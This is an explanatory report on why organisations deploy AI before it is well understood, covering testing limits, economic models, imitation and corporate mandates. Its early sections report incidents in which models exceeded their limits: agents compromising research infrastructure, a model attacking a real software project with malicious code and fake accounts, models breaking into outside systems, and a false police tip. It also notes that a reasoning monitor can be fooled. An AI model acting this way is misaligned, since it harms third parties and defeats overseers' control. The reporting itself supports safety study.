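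In the summer of 2026, OpenAI twice learned something important about its systems after it had begun running them. In July, it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with more restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it found early evidence that one of those models, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities, and moved work on the model into more secure environments.

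The same episode is evidence that a developer can stop even during a race. OpenAI did, and the August restriction reduced its research less than one might expect. In the week after it took effect, the computing power that the company gave to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads it analysed, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by using other models. A restriction on one model is easier to accept when the developer can use the computing power for other work.

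Outsiders still have little evidence by which to judge a system. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities had been advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Competition can therefore keep outsiders from checking a system, as well as shorten the time for tests.

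Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. The company may be using the model throughout those 30 days, so some proposals would require a waiting period before internal use.

### What the tests miss

Tests of capability are becoming less precise. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In early 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test set. The set had few very long tasks that could separate strong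 models from stronger ones, and for many of those METR had guessed how long a person would need.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, but they do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

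Results on real work can differ greatly from test results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from inside two developers. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. Part of the gap may arise because real projects have vague instructions and unprepared files. An adopter who relies on a benchmark may trust a system with work it can't do, while a developer who relies on a test that has become too easy for the model may underestimate it and give it more access than its safeguards can handle.

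Testing how a system will behave is harder still. In July 2026, AISI was measuring the hacking skills of several models, and asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. The model tried to complete the task by attacking a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no harm to anyone.

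The institute found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to an incident report that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs.

One explanation is that the model thought it was in a simulation. The institute's researchers examined this by rebuilding the situation in a closed environment and running it again (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced behaviour.

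This makes it difficult to dismiss the incident as a product of artificial conditions. Public versions have safeguards that the test had removed, and those might well have blocked the attack. But the model's poor judgement about where its task ended would matter just as much in an office, where an agent also has internet access and a goal. The finding also casts doubt on a common method of supervision, in which people or other AI systems read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, because a monitor that accepts "these people are simulated" as an honest mistake would let the attack through.

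The institute was testing the model's skill at hacking. The test also revealed the model's disregard for limits, but only because the institute had left a connection to the outside world.

In a similar case, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This suggests that such break-ins are rare, but it is still a concern that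 a leading developer took seven months to notice one in its own tests.

In October, a further Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described cases in which Claude acted on real websites without permission, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

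### What real use can teach

These failures of testing are also the best argument for early use. Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases systems in stages, watches how people use them and corrects the faults before it releases something stronger. Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that no laboratory can foresee everything that millions of users will try, and that gradual releases give governments and the public time to adapt. In this view, the alternative is a long period of secret development that ends with one enormous release.

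Several of the faults described above appeared only when a system had access to the real internet or a real research network. A developer that had kept its agents isolated from both would not have learned about them. If companies used strong systems internally but withheld them from the public, outsiders would also know less about AI while the companies' lead grew.

However, developers learn from real use only what someone notices. The false police tip went undetected for two months at the company that built the model, even though it had the transcripts and a staff of specialists, which an ordinary adopter lacks. Developers also have to learn the lessons before the next model arrives and be able to act on them. OpenAI could move its researchers to another model within a week, but a bank that has rebuilt its loan department around an agent may need much longer, even if it learns about the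 fault on the same day.

### What delay costs

More people may also die if developers wait. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that AI far beyond human ability could prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom, who also wrote the story of the treacherous turn, thinks the danger is real.

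His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the assumption about medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

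Bostrom also asks how long it would be worth delaying a launch so that safety research can lower the risk. In his simplified model, a person with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years has a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year. If the launch carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, waiting a year is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by at least about two percentage points. The longest waits make sense when safety research advances at a moderate pace, because very fast progress makes a short wait sufficient and very slow progress lowers the risk too little to justify waiting. Unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

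The calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations will accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction, as Bostrom himself showed in 2003. The calculation also concerns the launch of a superintelligence that transforms medicine, and most early uses of AGI will have no such benefit. If an insurer waits a year before letting an agent settle claims, the delay won't cause anyone to die of old age, and medical researchers could use the same system in the meantime.

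For many of the parameter values Bostrom tried in the paper, the best course was to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Waiting, early use or a small trial

Whether early use is worth its risk depends largely on whether an adopter can undo it and whether a fault could be found without using the system. Suppose a system earns 10 this year. After that, it is worth 100 if it is sound, which has a probability of 0.9, and −200 if it has a serious fault. Within a year, everyone will know whether it is sound, even if no one uses it.

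If the adopter can't undo the deployment, the choices are worth:

Deploy now: 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80

Wait a year: 0.9 × 100 = 90

Waiting gives up 10 but avoids an expected loss of 20. If the adopter can remove a faulty system without loss, deploying now is worth 10 + 90 = 100. Deploying now is then better than waiting, even though the system is just as dangerous as before.

Most real cases lie between these two, because a faulty system can be removed, but at some cost. If removal costs C, deploying now is worth 100 − 0.1C, which is better than waiting if C is below 100. An adopter that underestimates the cost of removal will therefore deploy too early, even if it estimates the risk of a fault correctly.

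In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled an economy adopting a new technology that makes many industries more productive but might turn out to cause serious damage. Some industries that adopt it can't switch back, and society gradually learns how dangerous it is. The best policy in the model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as confidence in the technology's safety grows. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

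Their most surprising result is that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. In the example above, suppose the later values double to 200 and −400 while this year's earnings stay at 10. Deploying now is then worth 150 and waiting is worth 180, so the advantage of waiting triples from 10 to 30. This holds only if the damage grows along with the benefits, which seems reasonable for AI because a more capable system can do more harm when it goes wrong.

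In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about harms simply as time passes. The economist Joshua Gans challenged this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). If people learn about harms only by using the technology, waiting delays both the learning and the benefits. Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

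Suppose, in the example, that the fault shows up only in use. An adopter who waits a year learns nothing, and deploying then is worth 90 − 20 = 70, less than the 80 from deploying now. The adopter could instead run the system at a tenth of full scale for a year, in a part of the business where the system is easy to switch off. It would earn 1 from the trial and expand only if the system proved sound, for a total of 1 + 90 = 91, which is more than it would get from either waiting or irreversible full deployment.

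That answer assumes the trial always reveals the fault. If the trial catches a faulty system only half the time, its value falls to 81, and if it catches one less than 45% of the time, it would be better to deploy everywhere at once. A small trial will catch a common error, but it could easily miss one that occurs once in a million transactions, or a system that behaves well only while people are able to correct it. Full deployment might reveal the second kind of fault, but too late for the knowledge to be of use.

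The trial also takes a year, during which a rival may win customers. In the example, an adopter that expects to lose more than about 12% of the system's later value during the trial would do better to deploy at once, despite the one-in-ten chance of losing 200.

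## Why companies adopt AI: costs, rivals and investors

A trial is expensive mainly because a company can lose business to rivals while it waits for the results. Suppose two insurers sell similar policies and one starts settling claims with AI. Its costs fall, so it can lower its prices and still earn more on each policy than before. Customers begin to switch. The second insurer can match the new price and earn less per policy, or keep the old price and sell fewer. Either way, it has less money to invest, and shareholders and lenders may prefer its rival. The second insurer's managers now have a reason to adopt AI even if they think nobody understands the system well enough.

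### A game with two companies

The table shows what one company earns in a year, in millions of dollars.

| The company's choice | Rival doesn't adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Don't adopt | 10 | 6 |
| Adopt | 13 | 8 |

The company earns 3 more by adopting if its rival holds back and 2 more if its rival adopts, so it should adopt either way. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both adopt and each earns 8, although each would have earned 10 if neither had adopted.

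They earn less partly because competition forces them to pass their savings on to customers. Each also risks its AI failing in a way nobody has discovered yet. Suppose this risk costs each company an average of 1 a year. The cost won't appear in the accounts until something goes wrong, so in most years each company will report a profit of 9.

The pressure to adopt depends on how much a company loses by holding back. If long contracts or loyal customers let it keep 9 while its rival adopts, it does better by holding back than by adopting too, which would earn it 8, so only one of the two will adopt. If a regulator charged each adopter more than 3 a year for the danger its system poses to others, neither would adopt.

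Adoption can leave both companies worse off and still benefit society, because customers gain from lower prices. Suppose AI cuts each company's costs by 4, but its reported profit still falls from 10 to 9. Customers must then be paying each company 5 less, or 10 less in all. The two companies lose 4 in total, counting the risk, so customers and companies together gain 6. If the savings came entirely from wages and the former staff never find other work, they lose 8, and everyone together loses 2. If they soon find equally good jobs, the gain of 6 stands.

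*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a similar trap with a different cause: laid-off workers buy less. With the paper's illustrative values, a worker costs 100 and the AI that replaces them costs 30, so the company saves 70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If ten equal companies share the market, the one that automated the job bears only 3.5 of that loss. Each further job is harder to automate, and each company stops when the difficulty outweighs its own gain. The ten companies end up automating nearly twice as many jobs as would maximise their joint profits. They do so even if they foresee the result, because automating is profitable for each company whatever the others do.

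The size of this effect depends on how much the workers would have spent in their own industry. An insurer's former staff don't spend half their income on insurance. If they spent 2%, the industry would lose 1.4 instead of 35, and the trap would almost disappear. The model is therefore more convincing for a whole economy than for any one industry.

### Competition over checking

Once all companies use AI, they compete on how closely people supervise it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand decisions over to AI.

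Suppose a claims handler costs $60 an hour and needs an hour to settle a claim. If an AI system does the work for $1 and the handler spends 15 minutes checking the result, settling the claim costs $16, of which $15 is for checking. An insurer that checks only one claim in ten pays an average of $2.50 per claim, and its rivals must find a way to match that.

Cutting back on checks may be sensible. If one claim in 100 contains an error that costs $500, checking costs $15 a claim to prevent an average loss of $5. But if one claim in 10,000 contains an error that costs $1 million, the average loss is $100 a claim, and checking is well worth the $15. An insurer that settles 1,000 claims a year would see such an error about once a decade, and until then its records would make the checks look like a waste of money.

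Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to spread because the cost of automating a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person verify the result. In their account, the first popular AI products produced things that people could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. Longer tasks take longer to check, but companies are still under pressure to automate them, so they start to use work that nobody has verified. Each company keeps the savings while other people bear part of the risk. Using one AI system to check another may give false confidence, since both can miss the same errors.

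This is a theory, and it is weakest where a computer can easily check the answer, as with a formal mathematical proof. It is stronger for a legal strategy or a loan decision, where even experts may disagree about what a good answer is.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the cost of reviewing AI output, more than the number of errors, may limit adoption in regulated companies. Checking a figure copied from a form is much faster than finding and copying it, so the software saves money even if someone reviews every result. In work that needs judgement, checking takes nearly as long as deciding, so full review removes the savings. A company will probably leave such work to people if the law requires full review, but otherwise it can adopt the system and review less.

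Even a company that wants its employees to check AI output carefully may struggle to motivate them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose an employer can see only whether the final result is correct, and careful checking costs an employee $1 worth of effort per item. If the AI is wrong once in 100 items, checking raises the chance of a correct result by one percentage point, so the employer must pay at least $100 per correct item to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 items, the minimum payment rises to $1,000.

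A company in this position might delay adoption, drop the human checks, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes another way to encourage effort, using audits to create an incentive that depends on how often the employer audits rather than how often the AI fails. But audits cost money too, and a company under price pressure will be tempted to skip them.

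### How much companies use AI

Three regular surveys show how far AI adoption has gone. The U.S. Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of US businesses about AI every two weeks, as it explains in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of US employees from a panel that Gallup recruits at random. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on adopting AI. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of world output. The latest Census figures come from a Goldman Sachs report described in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

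| Respondents | Findings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses (Census Bureau) | 25.0% use AI, and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months | Published December 2026 |
| US employees (Gallup) | 53% use AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily | August 2026 |
| Managers and employees worldwide (McKinsey) | 37% say AI has contributed to their organisation's operating profit | May to June 2026 |

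The Census figure is lower partly because it counts a small shop the same as a large bank. Around the start of 2026, 18% of US firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Employees may also use a chatbot without their employer's involvement.

Business use of AI has risen fairly quickly since then and is now 2.3 percentage points above what businesses predicted six months earlier. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because in November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

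Little of this use amounts to wide deployment. In May, 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI said it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Large companies are going further. Among McKinsey's respondents at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation had moved beyond experiments and pilots to scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the figure stayed at 22%.

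About 37% of respondents reported that AI made some contribution to operating profit in both 2025 and 2026, even though more organisations were scaling AI. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of their organisation's profit to AI and called its effect significant. Yet 60% expected their organisation to spend more on AI over the next year.

One explanation is that AI doesn't yet save most companies much. It may speed up individual tasks without removing the meetings and approvals around them. The two-company game also predicts flat profits. A company that would have earned 6 without AI earns 8 with it, so AI is worth 2 a year to it. But its managers remember earning 10, so they may tell a survey that AI has contributed nothing. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on prices and on similar companies that didn't adopt AI, which McKinsey's survey doesn't provide.

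Employment figures give some support to the first explanation. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Lichtenberg cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that US employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 and for just 1,265 in October. These counts leave out jobs that companies leave unfilled, and a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Even so, the figures give little sign that most companies have already used AI to cut labour costs sharply.

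### Investing before the value is clear

If most companies can't yet show a profit from AI, fear of falling behind later may explain more of their spending than present competition does. IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries with the research firm Oxford Economics, and 64% said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. The executives surveyed also said that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return in recent years.

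IBM paid for the survey and sells AI systems and consulting, so it benefits when executives worry about falling behind. In the foreword, its vice chairman wrote that leaders who don't use AI have decided "not to compete". The question behind the 64% figure covered technology in general, not just AI. The executives were also less reckless than that figure suggests. Only 37% agreed that it is better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow", so many seem willing to buy early but not to accept a bad result.

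The next year's survey, IBM (2026), also covered 2,000 chief executives and dealt more directly with delegation. They said that, of the operational decisions for which a company can write down rules and limits in advance, AI already makes 25% without human intervention, and they expected this to reach 48% by 2030. These figures are estimates, and chief executives of large organisations may not know how often their staff step in. Only 10% said advanced AI was mainly driving growth, whereas two years earlier 49% had expected generative AI to be their main source of growth by 2026, according to Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026).

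In another IBM survey, 80% of technology chiefs said their chief executive had ordered an AI transformation, but only 11% felt fully ready for the number of agents they expected to deploy within a year. The survey also found that 77% of organisations said adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it, according to Athens CEO's *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap* (2026). IBM sells products for this problem too, but it would be odd for so many technology chiefs to exaggerate their own lack of control.

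### Why the sellers need customers soon

Developers and cloud companies also have reasons to push other companies to adopt AI quickly. Companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related equipment and buildings in 2026, according to the Goldman Sachs report. In the spring, the five largest cloud companies alone were on track to spend more than $650 billion. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) notes that this spending makes sense only if their customers eventually achieve the productivity gains that most have yet to see.

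Uncertainty about demand is a reason for a company to delay building a data centre, but once the centre is built, leaving it idle is expensive. If the equipment lasts five years on average, $1 trillion of it loses about $200 billion in value each year, whether or not anyone uses it. Companies that borrowed the money also owe interest. A seller with idle machines gains from any customer who pays more than the cost of running them, so it has reason to use low prices and free trials to win customers now, including those that would benefit from waiting a year.

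This pressure would be strongest if demand fell short, but so far sales have grown quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue grew by 63% and Amazon's by 28%. Still, about one in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

Investors may also push companies to adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect capital to flow to companies that rely on AI because they can grow without hiring and training people at the same rate. Managers may already think investors care, since more than half of the information technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, mentioned AI and labour together when they presented their third-quarter results. These mentions don't show that investors punish companies for waiting, and a company can satisfy investors with an announcement while changing little in its daily work.

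### The argument that adoption will stay slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. New methods can appear suddenly, but someone must turn them into products, and organisations must then change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

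Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, since it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail, and regulators often enforce caution.

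One of their examples also supports the opposite worry. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help give an early warning. The failure is a good reason to be cautious about such models, but hospitals were already using this one when the fault became known.

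The 2026 figures mostly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the overall pace of adoption. Three quarters of US businesses still report no AI use, and only one employee in six uses it every day. Even in corporate IT, the function where agents were most common, only 12% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation was scaling them. Software development has moved faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In 2025 they thought AI's effect on real programming was modest, but by 2026 OpenAI's agents were doing more work than its research staff. Programmers can use automated tests to check much of what an agent writes, so the work of checking should hold adoption back least in this field.

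The surveys don't separate dangerous uses of AI from harmless ones, so they can't be used to test Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim. Finance has the second-highest rate of daily use in Gallup's data, at 29%, but Gallup counts a banker who summarises emails with AI the same as one who approves loans with it. The two-company game also predicts caution where regulators make adopters pay for failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore least reassuring about work that regulators don't treat as dangerous, such as customer service or programming, even though an agent with access to a company's systems could do serious damage there.

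Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledge that an attacker can misuse a system without waiting for organisations to change. For the other harms, the pace of adoption matters less than whether knowledge of the risks keeps up with adoption. Electricity stayed much the same during the decades factories spent adapting to it, but a company that takes two years to fit AI into its work will probably finish with a model that didn't exist when it started.

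## Why organisations copy one another's adoption

Some organisations may be adopting AI largely because others like them already have, so expected savings and fear of a rival's lower prices may not explain all the spending on it. This imitation affects safety as well as money, because an organisation that copies another's decision to adopt may not repeat the checks that should have come before it.

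### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell described three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike, even as their managers try to change them. Each of these processes could spread AI.

Coercion comes from someone the organisation depends on. If a car maker required its suppliers to handle orders through an AI agent, a small supplier would have to comply whether or not the agent saved it money. Organisations imitate others when they are uncertain. A hospital board that can't judge AI systems for reading scans may buy the one that neighbouring hospitals use. People carry professional norms between organisations. Programmers who worked with coding agents at one company expect to have them at the next, and managers hear similar advice from the same business schools and consultants.

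Bad news affects these pressures differently. A worrying safety test might deter the hospital, but the supplier would have to keep using the agent until the car maker changed its mind.

### How a wrong choice can spread

Imitation can mislead everyone even if each organisation reasons perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model, in which an informational cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to ignore their own evidence and follow those who decided before them.

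Suppose organisations decide one after another whether to adopt an AI system that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each runs a private trial that gives the right answer two times in three. Each can see earlier organisations' decisions but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an organisation tosses a coin.

Suppose the system is unsound. The first organisation follows its own trial, so it adopts with a probability of 1/3. If it adopts, the second can infer that the first trial was favourable. If the second organisation's own trial is also favourable, it adopts. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin. Once the first has adopted, the chance that the second does too is therefore 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

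| What the first two organisations do | Probability if the system is unsound | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 2/9 | Everyone after them adopts |
| Both reject | 5/9 | Everyone after them rejects |
| One adopts and one rejects | 2/9 | The third organisation starts afresh |

If the first two organisations adopt, the third should adopt even if its own trial is unfavourable. Two adoptions imply a 71% chance that the system is sound, and an unfavourable trial lowers this only to 56%. The fourth organisation knows that the third would have adopted anyway, so it learns nothing from the third adoption and faces the same choice. When the first two disagree, the process repeats until a cascade begins. Later organisations copy a wrong choice in two out of seven sequences, or about 29%.

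That is barely better than the 33% error rate of organisations that ignore one another. If 101 organisations published their trial results instead, the majority result would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

A thousand adopters can therefore provide no more evidence about risk than the first two did. Those two decisions may rest on one favourable trial and a coin toss. Later adopters may have run trials that found faults, but nobody can tell from their decisions. A regulator or customer who treats the number of users as a sign of safety counts the same evidence many times.

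The problem can be worse if one organisation has a reputation for knowing more. Even a slightly better-informed leader can start a cascade alone, so that everyone's choice rests on a single piece of evidence, according to a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). Large companies tend to adopt AI first, and smaller ones may assume that the large ones checked it thoroughly.

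Cascades can also hold back a good technology. In the example, everyone rejects a sound system 29% of the time. Rejection becomes more likely if organisations think adopting an unsound system would do them serious harm. If the loss from an unsound system were four times the gain from a sound one, an organisation should adopt only if it was at least 80% sure the system was sound. A favourable trial makes the first organisation only 67% sure, so it would refuse, and so would everyone after it. Cascades towards dangerous adoption are therefore most likely where adopters underestimate the harm or other people bear it.

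New public evidence can easily break a cascade. In the example, one published trial with an unfavourable result would make the next organisation rely on its own trial again. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible case from a New Mexico village, where a hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse. Bad news about an AI system would deter organisations that had not yet adopted it, but those already using it might find it harder to go back than the growers, who only had to plant the old seed again.

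### Orders to use AI

Some adoption begins with an order from the top, as it did for most of the technology chiefs IBM surveyed. In the same survey, 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track, according to Athens CEO.

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant in March 2025. After a month, only 14.8% had tried it. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees who failed once and set a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay for those who failed repeatedly.

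In April, 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1% did in May. But among those who used it, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity surged towards the end of each month. The researchers, who could read the queries, found that 31% were repeats or unrelated to work.

The company lowered the target to 100 in July, but its branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare employees under the two targets. The lower target cut the average employee's queries by 29 a month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Useful queries hardly changed, and monthly sales rose by 7% among the sales staff, the only group whose individual performance the researchers could measure.

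The order did bring in many people who might never have tried the assistant, and some of them found real uses for it. The study shows how badly a count of queries can overstate useful adoption, though it can't show whether the company would have done better without any target. If the company had advertised its padded figures, other companies might have copied it.

### Adopting for reputation

*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) argues that managers adopt new techniques partly to look rational and up to date. When nobody can measure which technique works best, owners and other supporters judge managers by whether they use currently admired methods. Consultants, management gurus, business schools and the business press compete to define which methods are admired.

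Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a meeting in which workers discuss how to improve their products. An estimated 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, adopted quality circles in the early 1980s. By 1987, more than 80% of the adopters had dropped them. He thinks managers adopt fashionable techniques partly to learn how to solve real problems, not merely because they are gullible.

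Appearing up to date can earn a person respect from colleagues, help a company raise money from investors, or help a manager keep their job. The evidence for these motives differs.

Colleagues influence who tries AI. Researchers at Microsoft tracked tens of thousands of the company's engineers after it introduced a coding agent in early 2026. An engineer's odds of trying the agent roughly tripled if more than a quarter of their colleagues under the same senior manager used it, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Continued use depended on whether the agent suited the engineer's work. Colleagues may have been teaching one another as well as competing for status, and this result doesn't show how much each mattered.

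Status is a more obvious motive in "tokenmaxxing", the practice of using as much AI as possible to impress managers and co-workers (Mousicos, *What is Tokenmaxxing*, 2026). Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token. At Meta, an employee built a ranking that covered more than 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". The top user consumed about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost more than $1.4 million at list prices, according to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026). Amazon also introduced a ranking, and employees soon climbed it by giving the AI pointless tasks. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) presents Amazon's experience as a warning to other employers.

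A company that wants to impress investors can exaggerate its use of AI instead of adopting it. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI, and they paid a combined $400,000 in penalties. *Caught up in the AI rat race*, a study of this "AI washing", points out that competition could also encourage "AI hushing", in which a company understates its investment to keep rivals from learning about it. Corporate statements are therefore a poor measure of how much companies use AI.

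Investors may look for more than the appearance of adopting AI. *Herding Toward AI* (Godoy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely companies followed their peers in building up staff with AI skills. Companies that followed their peers and were also good at absorbing outside knowledge attracted about $630,000 more in capital investment. Better-run companies might attract both skilled staff and capital, so the study doesn't prove that investors were rewarding imitation.

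Managers can feel pressure to adopt AI to protect their own careers, even when nobody else gains. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1990 model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, in which managers copy one another to protect their reputations. Suppose a manager who holds back has a 50% chance of losing the job if AI succeeds at rival companies. A manager who adopts has only a 10% chance of losing it if AI fails everywhere, because every rival made the same mistake. Adopting is then safer for the manager whenever AI has more than about a 17% chance of success. A company that would gain as much from success as it would lose from failure would want a chance of at least 50%.

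Employers have begun to put similar pressure on ordinary staff. Meta told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a focus of their 2026 performance reviews. Huxiu reported that Meta cut almost 8,000 jobs in May and that 26 employees sued, alleging that the company had considered their AI use in the decision and had kept measuring it while they were on medical or parental leave. Stoller (2026) reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* that the cybersecurity company Mimecast also grades employees on AI but gives no credit for the time they save. A rule like that at least gives employees less reason to use AI only to look busy.

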